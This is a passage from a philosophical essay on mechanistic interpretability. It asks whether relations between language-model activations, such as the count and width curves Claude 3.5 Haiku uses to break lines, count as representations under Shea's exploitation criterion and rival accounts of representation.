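Todd and colleagues' results contain some evidence that models respond to how the words in a prompt are related. When they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that each word had the wrong partner, GPT-J's accuracy over six tasks was only 39.1% on questions it had answered correctly with the right pairs. The shuffled prompts contained the same kinds of words, so the pairing must have mattered. Some part of the model presumably combines information about each word with information about its partner.

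However, a model could also recognise a relation by testing candidates, without computing an offset. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) identifies the relation between two words, such as "nose" and "smell", in this way. Its method applies each of a set of function vectors to "nose" and measures how probable each one makes "smell". It then adds the vectors together, giving more weight to those that made "smell" more probable, and uses the sum to complete an analogy.

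To find out what a model does, an experimenter could use a prompt such as "France: Paris, Poland:", which conveys the relation only through its example. The experimenter would change the vectors for "France" and "Paris" before the last position takes in information from them, and see whether the model still answers "Warsaw". The possible mechanisms make different predictions, provided the changes are large enough to matter:

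| Change | The model subtracts "France" from "Paris" | It recognises "Paris" as a capital and adds a stored vector | It compares the two words in some other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" alone moves | answer changes | still "Warsaw" | answer changes |
| "Paris" alone moves | answer changes | answer changes | answer changes |
| Both move by the same amount | still "Warsaw" | answer changes | answer probably changes |

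The experimenter could also record what the feed-forward blocks add at the last position. If the model subtracts, shifting the vector for "Paris" slightly should change the added vector correspondingly, and shifting the vector for "France" the same way should cause the opposite change. If the model selects from stored vectors, small shifts should make little difference until the model selects a different stored vector.

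A positive result for subtraction would support Williams's speculative mechanism and establish causal sensitivity to the offset. It would leave success relevance open, because the offset might help only because it matches how people write about countries and capitals.

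## Counting characters to decide where a line ends

GPT2-Medium can get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" without comparing two vectors. Breaking lines in fixed-width text is harder to do that way, because whether another word fits depends on both the length of the current line and the usual line length in that text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their own company, Anthropic, stores these two lengths in separate vectors and that some of its attention heads compare them.

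### Will "aluminum" fit?

One example in the paper's 2026 version is a text whose lines hold at most 50 characters. The last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long and leaves room for 8 more. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should predict a newline, the token that ends a line. If the text were about element 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it needs only 4 characters with the space before it.

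People can see how much room is left, but a language model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't include each token's length in characters. The limit of 50 isn't stated in the text either, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width. It could not have done this by memorizing where the breaks fell in its training texts.

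### Two curves and the heads that compare them

The model starts by estimating the length of the current line. Five attention heads in its first layer effectively multiply the number of tokens since the last newline by about four characters per token, then correct for tokens that are unusually long or short. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

A linear probe can recover this count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, not the straight line that the probe's score might suggest. The curve looks like a helix in three of its dimensions, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among the averages. At each newline, the model also uses a similar curve to store the width of the line that has just ended. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines the widths of several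 earlier lines.

What they call boundary heads then compare the current count with the stored width. A simplified version with plain circles shows how. Let each character turn a vector by 6 degrees, so that a count of 42 points at 252 degrees and a width of 50 points at 300 degrees. Suppose a head's query matrix turns the count forward by 48 degrees, or 8 characters, while its key matrix leaves the width alone. For a count i and a width w, the dot product is then

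$$s(i,w)=\cos\big(6^\circ\,(w-i-8)\big)$$

The score is highest when exactly 8 characters remain, whatever the width. A second head could turn the count by 14 characters instead.

| Width | Count | Characters left | Head tuned to 8 | Head tuned to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 58 | 50 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 39 | 11 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | −0.67 | −0.10 |

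The first head alone can't distinguish 5 characters left from 11, but the two heads together can. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several boundary heads with different offsets for the same reason. One responds about equally to 5 and 17 characters left, and the others distinguish the two cases.

The curves make this comparison possible. If the model stored each length as a single number, a dot product could only multiply the two lengths. A line with 8 characters left would then give 2,100 if it held 42 of 50 characters and 7,380 if it held 82 of 90, so no single threshold could identify lines that were nearly full.

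The boundary heads' outputs add up to a new vector that indicates how many characters remain. Late in the model, this quantity and the length of the likely next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. With r characters remaining and a next word of length j, the rule is to break the line if

$$r-j<0$$

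The result is −2 for "aluminum" and 4 for "tin". Gurnee and colleagues derived a boundary from averaged vectors, and it separated real cases fairly well, with a score of 0.91 (chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1). This last step resembles the sorting network's subtraction. The boundary heads compare two separate vectors in an earlier step.

### Changing the count or the width

To test this account, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count in the "aluminum" example. Where h is the model's vector and $\mu_c$ is the average vector for a count of c, they computed

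$$h'=h-\mu_{42}+\mu_c$$

in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six dimensions that contain the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Deleting those dimensions made the model much worse at predicting newlines but had little effect on its other predictions. Similar changes to the later vector for characters remaining had similar effects.

Replacing the count changes both a position and a relation, as moving one city's vector does. But here the count alone can't determine whether the line should end. A line of 42 characters should end before "aluminum" if the line width is 50, but not if it is 90. Because the model handles both cases correctly, it must somehow combine the count with the width.

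The weights of the boundary heads indicate how it does so. Before a boundary head acts, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one boundary head's query and key matrices transform them, the similarity is almost 1 when the count is slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost none of this pattern.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) changed the stored length instead, in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, two random strings of equal length, followed by a third. The strings were 30, 40 or 50 characters long. They then inserted activations from a prompt whose strings had only 10 to 24 characters at the marks that closed the first two strings. The model usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length,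 although that string had not changed.

Dunefsky and colleagues traced this ability to three attention heads that compare the current position with a stored length, using the same arrangement of curves as Claude 3.5 Haiku. The heads also seem active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and cells in text tables. The researchers replaced all the activations at the closing marks, so their experiment isolates the stored length less precisely than the experiment on Claude isolates the count. But together, the two studies changed both the count and the stored length, and each change affected where the model expected the text to end.

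This is good evidence of causal sensitivity. The effect is also systematic in Shea's sense, since the same difference has much the same effect whether the line is 42 characters out of 50 or 82 out of 90. A further test could raise the count and the stored width by 20 characters each in the same prompt. If the model relies on the comparison, it should still break the line before "aluminum".

Shea also requires that the relation exist independently of how later processing reacts to the vehicles. The boundary head depends on how the counts are already arranged along the curve rather than creating the relation itself, even though the similarity is weak until its matrices act. We could rewrite the robot's look-up table to suit any shuffling of its letters, but we generally couldn't rewrite the head's matrices to suit a shuffling of the 150 count vectors, because the same matrix has to work for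 all of them. Once it determines where six independent vectors go, it also determines where every other vector in their six-dimensional space goes.

### Does a better match lead to better line breaks?

Success relevance is easier to assess here than for the map of cities, because the lengths are facts about the text itself. Whether the next word fits within the line's length limit largely determines whether the next token is a newline, so being right about the lengths helps a model predict the text correctly.

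The model also makes mistakes when something disturbs its measurement of a line. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks a place in a list of changes to a file. When they inserted "@@" in the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it as well as to the previous newline. The insertion also disrupted the model's prediction of a newline, which had a probability of 0.79 without it. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more. The model seems to go wrong because its internal lengths no longer match the real ones.

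In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried the other half of Shea's test, which is to improve the match. They used Llama-3.1-8B, whose count vectors also lie roughly on a helix. In one experiment, they trained the model to bring these vectors closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. In another, they trained it directly on line breaks.

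| Version of the model | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) | Average error in line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 characters |
| Trained on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 characters |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 characters |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error, as we would expect if a more accurate count improves line breaks. But the model with the best line breaks had a much less regular helix. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell just slightly, to 12.9 characters. Copying other small sets of dimensions, or activations from later layers, recovered much of the improvement, so the training must have changed more than the helix.

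This result casts doubt on the idea that the model needs a perfect helix, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that the model compares count and width. The helix in these experiments comes from probes, which may miss some directions that later layers use, and an evenly spaced helix may not be the arrangement that works best for the model's heads. Deleting the three dimensions in which the average count vectors vary most did greatly increase the original model's error, whereas deleting three random dimensions had little or no effect.

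How accurately a probe can read the count from a model is again a poor guide to how well the model predicts newlines. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the original study on freely available models. Linear probes for the count scored 0.74 in Pythia-160m and 0.72 in the larger Pythia-410m, but the smaller model predicted only 36% of newlines correctly and the larger one 64%. The smaller model may represent the count without comparing it properly with the line width.

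### The angle between the eyes

The evidence so far supports both parts of the exploitation criterion. But for a structural representation, Shea also requires that the relation between two vehicles stand for a relation between the things they represent. His example of a failure to meet this requirement is how the brain judges distance from the directions of the two eyes.

When someone looks at a nearby object, their eyes turn inwards. If the eyes are 6 cm apart and the object is 60 cm straight ahead, their directions differ by about 5.7 degrees. At 30 cm, they differ by about 11.4 degrees. Suppose one neuron's firing rate represents the direction of the left eye and another's represents the direction of the right eye. The difference between the two rates then indicates how far away the object is, and the brain can use it to guide a reaching movement.

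In this example, the brain is sensitive to a relation between two vehicles, and that relation helps explain why the hand reaches the object. But Shea argues that the difference in firing rates represents the object's distance, not a relation between the directions of the eyes. The brain uses two representations to work out a fact about a third thing. Shea thinks this is common wherever one stage of processing extracts new information from an earlier stage.

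### Is the remaining space a relation between two lengths?

In the line-breaking model, one vector represents that the current line has 42 characters, and the other represents that a full line has 50. Their alignment in the boundary head indicates that the current line is 8 characters short of a full one. That difference is a relation between the two lengths the vectors represent, so the case appears to meet Shea's further requirement.

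The two lengths determine the remaining space, because the space is the difference between them. When the model is right about how the two lengths compare, it is also right about the space, without any further fact about the world. The directions of the eyes don't determine the object's distance by themselves, because the distance also depends on how far apart the eyes are. In someone whose eyes were 7 cm apart, a difference of 5.7 degrees would mean that the object was about 70 cm away. The two cases therefore differ even if a critic counts the remaining space as a third thing, an empty stretch at the end of the line, just as the object is something other than the two eyes.

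The model also has a separate vector for the number of characters remaining. Like the printed label "65 km" on a map, this vector represents a relation without being one. The alignment of the other two vectors may also represent that relation, since a map can show the same distance with both a gap and a label. But someone who thinks that only the separate vector represents it could describe the boundary head as taking two lengths as input and producing a third.

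### Adding numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how GPT-J and two other models add numbers from 0 to 99. It found that the vector for a number encodes the number's position on a straight line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. On the circle for 10, each step is 36 degrees. To find the last digit of 27 + 45, a model could add the angle for 27 (252 degrees) to the angle for 45 (180 degrees). The total is 432 degrees, or 72 degrees after a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of the correct answer, 72.

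To test whether GPT-J uses these positions, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum and replaced the vector for the first number with that of another number. The new vector raised the model's score for the new correct answer by up to 8.34. A version rebuilt from the line and the circles alone raised it by up to 7.21, and one rebuilt from an ordinary polynomial curve by only 3.09. So the positions of numbers on the helix matter to the model's answers. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two positions into their sum. Small networks trained on a related task can learn at least two different methods for this step.

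Even if GPT-J does add angles, the sum seems more like the distance of the object in Shea's example than like the remaining space on a line. The model computes a third number from two others, and the task doesn't require it to compare those two. Line breaking depends on how the two lengths compare. The distinction is a fine one, because "adds up to 72 with" is also a relation between numbers. If the distinction doesn't hold, the boundary heads still respond to a relation between vectors, and that relation still helps the model succeed, but only the vector for the remaining characters would represent the space.

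A helix alone therefore does not show that a model uses relations between the points on it. A model trained only on lines of up to 80 characters could break them using the position of the count on its curve and the length of the next word, without a second vector for the width. Gurnee and colleagues compare the parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to particular ranges of counts, such as 35 to 55, with place cells. The comparison suits how the model represents its position, but a rat's choice of route depends on the links between its place cells.

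Even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the relation with the best claim to content is between a count on one curve and a width on another, not between neighbouring points on the same curve. The boundary heads compare the count and the width with a learned bilinear form, not with the distances that a similarity analysis would measure. Such an analysis would find that the vectors for counts of 42 and 43 lie close together, but the boundary heads don't use this closeness in their comparison. It may simply belong to an organised sign system that helps the model tolerate small errors in counting.

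## Whether a relation that nothing uses should be called represented

The vectors for counts of 42 and 43 lie close together in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The boundary heads don't use this closeness, but some other part of such a large model might. The made-up sorting network is a simpler case because it never compares two words.

Suppose the network now has embeddings for thousands of words, and the distances between them mostly match similarities of meaning. One exception is "village", whose embedding is (9, 6). The network subtracts 6 from 9 and correctly outputs "place". But "city", at (4, 2), is 6.4 units from "village" and only 4.2 from "income", even though its meaning is closer to that of "village". Do the distances in this network represent similarities of meaning? If so, does the distance between "city" and "village" misrepresent how similar their meanings are?

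### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort existing ideas about representation into three levels: information, usability and use.

At the level of information, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, provided the dependence isn't spurious. By this standard, the sorting network's distances represent similarity in meaning, because the distance between two vectors helps to predict how similar the words are. Many computer scientists work at this level, where they can study, for example, how cleanly a network separates the factors that vary in its inputs without first settling whether its vectors really are representations.

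This standard is very easy to meet. By it, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and causes represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes. It also doesn't settle what is represented. A neuron in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a detail of some texture, so it represents all of these at once. The standard also can't account for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, so that they reach to the left for an object on the right. This person's visual system carries as much information about the object as anyone else's, so the mistake can't come from a lack of information. Likewise, the standard treats the odd vector for "village" as slightly weakening the overall match between distances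 and meanings, not as an error.

At the level of usability, the information must be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that later processing could use, or both. Baker and colleagues place similarity analysis at this level. Work at this level explains how a system could do a task. It also allows a representation to be mistaken. Suppose a brain region responds to an electrical socket as it does to a face. If the region's function is to detect people, the response is a mistake. At the level of information it would not be a mistake, because the region would represent "a face or something that looks like one".

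But the researcher decides what the job is. A researcher who thinks the sorting network's distances ought to guide judgements of similarity will call the distance between "city" and "village" an error, while one who thinks the network's only job is sorting will not.

It isn't clear that the distances are usable at all. Baker and colleagues point out that one part of a system can't use information in another part if that information doesn't reach it. The sorting network receives one word at a time, so when it processes "city", it no longer has the vector for "town". A researcher who has saved all the vectors can easily use the distances between them, but the network would first need a memory and a component that compares vectors.

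At the level of use, a state represents something only if it affects later processing. Researchers working at this level explain how a system does a task, usually by intervening on it. For instance, electrical stimulation of a face-selective region makes people see face-like things, and damage to it impairs their recognition of faces. A misrepresentation is a state that leads a system to act as if something were there when it isn't, as when a robot's hand closes on empty space. By this standard, the sorting network's distances represent nothing. The vector for "village" has caused no mistake, so its distance from "city" can't be a misrepresentation.

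Baker and colleagues also see limits to this level. Interventions on brains are imprecise, and finding that a state has effects doesn't settle what the state represents. Biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain controls snapping at prey, but they still disagree about whether that part represents food or small moving objects. At this level, states that matter only for later learning also don't count as representations.

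They think none of the levels is simply more correct than the others, because each suits different research. They also think it matters much less which notion "really is representation" once we see how many of them are useful.

### Content relative to a readout

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, propose a particularly permissive definition. Let h be an internal state, and let π be a readout, a procedure that extracts a signal from such states. Then

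$$h \text{ represents } s \iff s=\pi(h)$$

whatever caused h. In one experiment, they added noise to the activations of VGG19, an image-recognition network, and searched for the image whose own activations best matched the noisy ones. In the lower and middle layers, they could recover an image that correlated at more than 0.9 with the original even when the noisy activations correlated at only about 0.3 with the original activations. On their definition, then, a large region of activation space represents the same image.

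The definition allows for misrepresentation. If $\bar\pi(x)$ is the true signal for an input $x$, and $h$ is the state that $x$ causes, then $h$ misrepresents $x$ whenever $\pi(h)\neq\bar\pi(x)$, as long as the readout correctly tells at least some inputs apart. For example, someone who sees a rope and reports a snake is in a state that misrepresents the rope.

To apply this to distances, we can treat a pair of vectors as one state and let the readout return "similar" if the vectors are less than 2 units apart. The pair for "town" and "city" then represents them as similar, and the pair for "city" and "village" misrepresents them as dissimilar. But another readout could subtract the second number from the first in each vector and return "similar" if the two results have the same sign. The results for "city" and "village" are 2 and 3, so under this readout the same pair of vectors correctly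 represents them as similar.

This isn't a contradiction, because Onoo and colleagues always define content relative to a readout. The vectors alone therefore don't determine what they represent. In the rope example, the readout is the person's own report, which their brain produces. When Onoo and colleagues discuss dreams, the readout can also be a decoder that researchers have trained on waking brain activity. The definition treats both readouts the same way, whereas the exploitation criterion concerns only what the system itself does with its states.

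Permissive views of representation have large consequences for language models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if mental representation is just a matter of carrying information, there is no special barrier to these models representing the world.

### Stricter conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, suggests three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use this information to perform its task, and an activation must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

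Researchers include the criterion of misrepresentation because they want to explain why models fail. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. In Harding's view, an activation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks. The distance between "city" and "village" has no effect on what the sorting network does, so it fails the criterion of use and can't be incorrect either. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the criterion of misrepresentation is unnecessary, but without it the distances would still fail the criterion of use.

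Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets an even higher standard. Wu distinguishes natural information (such as what tree rings carry about a tree's age), statistical encodings (which include embeddings), and "content-manipulable representation". A content-manipulable representation stands for something, later operations respond to what it stands for, and it can be wrong by the system's own standards, not just an observer's. The sorting network's distances are at most part of a statistical encoding.

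Wu's standard might also exclude the made-up network that compares two words and answers "similar" when their vectors lie within 2 units of each other. Wu contrasts responding to what a state is about with responding to its position in a statistical space, and a distance is a relation between two such positions. But this contrast is hard to apply, because a mechanism can respond to what a state is about only by responding to some physical feature of it. A rat's brain responds to links between place cells, not directly to the distances between places. If the rat's brain meets the standard because the links match the distances and this match explains the rat's success, then the network seems to meet it too. If such a match is not enough, the rat's brain may not meet the standard either.

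### The same finding in different words

Hu and colleagues make much the same distinction as Shea but use different terms. They contrast information that is "merely represented", by which they mean everything that can be decoded, with information that later computations use. In their terms, the sorting network represents similarity of meaning but doesn't use it, whereas Shea would say that it carries information about similarity without representing it.

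Other authors recognize that "representation" is used in different senses. In a reply to critics, Shea mentions a thin use that just means "decodable". Harding notes that in machine learning the word often refers to any internal activation. Wu takes no position on whether weaker states should be called representations in other contexts.

| Account | Distances in the sorting network | Distances in the network that compares two words |
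|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, information | represent similarity | represent similarity |
| Baker and colleagues, usability | depends on who the user is | represent similarity |
| Baker and colleagues, use | represent nothing | represent similarity |
| Onoo and colleagues | represent similarity, relative to a readout that measures distance | the same |
| Harding | fail the criterion of use | meet all three criteria |
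| Wu | statistical encoding | unclear |
| Hu and colleagues | "merely represented" | represented and used |
| Shea | represent nothing | represent similarity, if the match explains success at the network's task |

Hu and colleagues and Shea disagree about the sorting network only in how they use the word "represented". Both would expect the network's answers to stay the same if someone changed the distances without changing the result of any subtraction. If they wrote "decodable" and "used" instead, they would no longer disagree about this case.

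The choice of word still matters because it can mislead. A reader who learns that the network "represents" similarity may infer that it sorted "village" correctly because it represents villages as being like towns. That is false on either usage, since the network did not use the similarity. Such misunderstandings may be common. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they thought about representation at, and which level they worked at in their publications. Some thought in terms of use but published in terms of usability, and nobody reported publishing at a higher level than they thought at. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some authors who report decoding are interested in use.

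Changing the vocabulary would not resolve every dispute, though. Some philosophers deny that use gives a relation content, and others accept that brains have content but deny that this content depends on success.

### Use without content

In *Similarity-Based Cognition*, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto defend radical enactivism, the view that much of cognition involves no representational content. They accept that an animal can succeed because a structure in its brain matches a structure in the world. But they reject an argument that many philosophers base on this. The argument is that a structure can match its target more or less closely, so it can be more or less accurate, and anything that can be accurate has content.

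Segundo-Ortin and Hutto object to the inference that if one thing matches another, it can be accurate or inaccurate about it. The level of the tide varies with the position of the moon, but only the claims people make about the moon from the tide can be false. The inference still fails when a system detects and corrects a poor match. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto describe a machine that tries a set of keys in a lock one by one. When a key won't turn, the resistance makes the machine try the next. The machine depends on a match between key and lock and responds when the match is poor, but no key describes the lock, rightly or wrongly.

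Shea can agree about the tide, because on his account a match alone is never enough for representation. The keys are a better counterexample, since the machine has a task and the match explains its success. Shea could reply that the machine responds only to resistance and doesn't compute anything from the shapes of its keys, whereas his definition requires an algorithm that runs on the vehicles and the relation between them. This answers the counterexample, but Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could still ask why an algorithm, or a history of success, should turn a match into a description.

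Shea's more general answer is that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. When the characters "@@" disrupted Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks, the model's internal measure of the line had apparently stopped matching the line. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could call this a misalignment that caused a failure, and see no reason to add that the model misrepresented anything. For Shea, the misalignment is already a misrepresentation, because the system relies on that correspondence for its task. Shea writes that "representations are not posited, they are discovered". Natural selection and learning favour systems that reach the same outcome under varied conditions, and calculating with internal states that correspond to the world is one good way to do this. He thinks that researchers who find this pattern have found representations.

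This dispute may be partly verbal too, but Segundo-Ortin and Hutto ask specifically that a state with content pick out its object under one description rather than another. They argue that theories based on biological function can explain why a frog snaps at black dots, but can't settle whether its visual system represents them as dots, flies or food.

They also doubt that rats use place cells as a map. In an experiment by Johnson and Redish, rats often paused at a junction where a wrong turn would add about 3 metres to their run. During these pauses, their place cells fired in sequence for locations ahead along one path and then the other. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply that this would count as planning only if some process evaluated the sequences, and that it remains unclear whether or where this happens. A defender of the exploitation criterion can accept this point, since they are asking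 for better evidence of use. Shea cites newer evidence from humans but agrees that it isn't conclusive.

Even if Segundo-Ortin and Hutto are right, their argument gives no reason to think the sorting network's distances have content. If a match that a system uses doesn't amount to representation, neither does a match that it doesn't use. Their argument challenges the claim that use is sufficient for content, but not the claim that it is necessary.

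The philosopher Frances Egan objects that Shea's theory yields determinate contents only with the help of pragmatic considerations. She adds that content is not strictly necessary for explanation in cognitive science and serves only as a heuristic. On a view like hers, a researcher might find it convenient to describe unused distances as representing similarity, but the description would not help explain how the network sorts words.

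### Content without success

Rupert (2021), in *Content without Function*, accepts that brains represent things but denies that content depends on success. In his view, cognitive science tries to explain how people's behaviour departs from the null hypothesis, the assumption that two things are unrelated. For example, the null hypothesis for a reading test is that people's answers are unrelated to the text. In fact they are closely related, and psychologists can use representations to explain why without treating good answers as successes.

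It is unclear what success would mean in some of Rupert's cases. For example, people with Cotard's syndrome believe that they are dead, someone may throw a broken can-opener across the room in frustration, and people exposed to the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to say "lamp" when asked to name pieces of furniture. Rupert also objects that, on Shea's account, a creature without enough of a history would have no representations, because none of its behaviour would have become established through success.

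He proposes a statistical approach instead. A researcher could measure how strongly a certain brain state has correlated with Pat's presence in the past, and then work out how much of the variation in whether the person greets Pat is explained by this correlation. Evolution, learning and other causal links could each account for part of the variation.

The difference between the two numbers in each word's vector completely determines the sorting network's answer, so distance explains nothing more once the analysis includes that difference. If the analysis leaves it out, the distances might seem to have content on this approach, because words with nearby vectors tend to get the same answer and distance therefore predicts which words the network will sort together. Rupert's proposal drops success relevance, but a careful version would still need something like causal sensitivity.

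Shea replies that he doesn't mean "success" as praise. Stabbing someone in the heart can be a success in his sense, just as catching a child who falls off a climbing frame can. He thinks delusions fit his account, since they disrupt patients' lives partly because the patients misrepresent the world. In priming cases such as "stamp" and "lamp", he says properties of the vehicles, not their contents, explain the behaviour. He also points out that every science studies how things vary together, so Rupert still has to say what is special about representation.

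The reply about priming also applies to embeddings. If "stamp" brings "lamp" to mind because the brain's states for the two words are alike, then that similarity, a relation between vehicles, affects what the person says. But the similarity doesn't help the person name furniture by matching anything in the world. The brain would be causally sensitive to the relation without meeting the condition of success relevance, so the relation seems to represent nothing.

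### Relations that a system could come to use

Some unused relations are much closer to being useful than others. Shea calls a correspondence *potentially exploitable* if the system's processing can readily become sensitive to the relation between the vehicles, or if the system can readily put its vehicles into a relation to which its processing is already sensitive. Potential exploitability comes in degrees, and Shea doesn't consider it enough for content.

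Shea gives children's number words as one example. To a child who can't yet count, "one", "two" and "three" are just sounds. Once the child has learned to recite them in order, each word tends to bring the next to mind, and the child can use this relation in later reasoning. Adults can use mnemonics in a similar way. "Will a jolly man make a jolly visitor?" gives the initials of the first eight US presidents in order, so anyone who remembers it can work out that Van Buren came after Jackson.

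Fine-tuning can have the same effect on a neural network. Suppose an engineer gives the sorting network a new component that stores one word's vector, compares it with the next word's, and rates how similar the two words are. The embeddings stay the same, but their distances now affect the network's output, and the ratings are good because the distances match similarities of meaning. Baker and colleagues note that this kind of transfer requires only that the original model contain the right information in a usable format, whether or not the model used it.

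They regard such cases as a reason to study the information a system could use as well as the information it does use. Their example is someone who memorises a phrase in a foreign language by its sound. At first the person can do nothing with the phrase, but as they learn the language, it begins to help them respond. To explain how they learned, we have to mention that they had stored the phrase before it affected what they did.

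Shea's category makes this possible without giving the relation content in advance. The engineer could adapt the sorting network so easily because its distances matched similarities of meaning, but that match doesn't explain how the network sorted words before the change. The category also captures a difference that similarity analysis misses. A transformer that has both words in its context already combines pairs of vectors, so a small change to one attention head might be enough to make it compare them. The sorting network needs a new memory and a new component. Both networks could contain the same vectors and get the same score, but the distances would be easier to exploit in the transformer. Researchers could estimate how much easier by counting the training examples each network needs before it uses the distances.

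It also matters who makes the adjustment. A child can learn to count, but a network with fixed weights can't adapt itself, so an engineer has to make the adjustment, for example by adding a search program to an embedding model. If the system is the network alone, the distances between its embeddings may not be even potentially exploitable.

A relation may meet the exploitation criterion while it is affecting learning, as the dot products between embeddings may during gradient descent. Baker and colleagues treat solving a maze and learning to solve it as separate tasks, and a relation can be useful for one without being useful for the other. But a relation that would affect only future training doesn't yet meet the criterion.

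### Back-up pathways

Suppose another network has two ways to decide whether a pair of words is similar. It can check whether it sorts both words into the same category, or it can measure the distance between their vectors. One of these is its main route, and the other takes over only if the main route gives no answer. An experimenter who wants to know whether the network uses distances could easily get the wrong result:

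| Experiment | Distance is the back-up | Distance is the main route |
|---|---|---|
| Change the distances but not the categories | same answers | different answers |
| Delete the category check, then change the distances | different answers | different answers |
| Delete the component that measures distance | same answers | mostly the same answers, from the category check |

Deletion is misleading in the last row because the category check makes up for the missing component. Language models can likewise compensate for deleted attention heads. Hu and colleagues also describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted singing immediately, while permanent damage to it caused only temporary problems. Changing the distances while the component still works is a better test of whether distance is the main route.

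If distance is only the back-up, does it represent similarity while the main route is working? Shea's definition requires the correspondence between distance and similarity to help explain how the system performs its task, including under varied conditions. If the back-up has taken over before and given good answers, its distances represented similarity on those occasions. If it has never run, the correspondence looks exploitable but not yet exploited. It is still closer to use than a potentially exploitable correspondence, because the network could rely on it without changing.

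A system can have a back-up without representing anything. A frog with its brain destroyed can still wipe an irritant off different parts of its body, sometimes with a different limb. Shea says that if the frog just has a collection of direct reflexes, one of which takes over when another is unavailable, it achieves a reliable result without representations. He also distinguishes how we can tell that a system has representations from what makes it have them. An experiment can fail to detect that a system uses a relation because a back-up hides the effect.

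### Relations used only on rare inputs

A network might also store the answers for common pairs of words and measure distance only for unfamiliar pairs, which make up one in 10,000 of its inputs. If deleting the component that measures distance lowered its accuracy on these pairs from 100% to 50%, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.005 percentage points, which most tests would miss.

Whether the network meets Harding's criterion of use would depend on which inputs are tested. Harding treats a task as a finite set of inputs together with a measure of how good the outputs are. The network uses its distances to perform the task if the set includes unfamiliar pairs, but not if it contains only common ones. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes explanations less general. The restriction seems reasonable in this example because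 the network treats common and unfamiliar pairs differently, but the researcher has to say which inputs the claim covers.

Shea's definitions don't require a system to use a relation often. An animal may need a short cut to its burrow only a few times in its life, but its survival may depend on those few times. A rarely used distance can likewise have content if handling unfamiliar words is part of the network's task. But this wouldn't give content to the distance between every pair of vectors. The network has a stored answer for "town" and "city", so it doesn't use the distance between them, even if that distance closely matches their similarity and the network relies on distances between rarer words.

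In the sorting network we can rule out such exceptions, because for every word the formula uses only that word's two numbers. Researchers can't check a large language model on every possible input. If they find that a relation has no effect on their test sentences, they can conclude that the model doesn't use it for sentences like those. They would also need to understand the model's weights to conclude that it never uses the relation.
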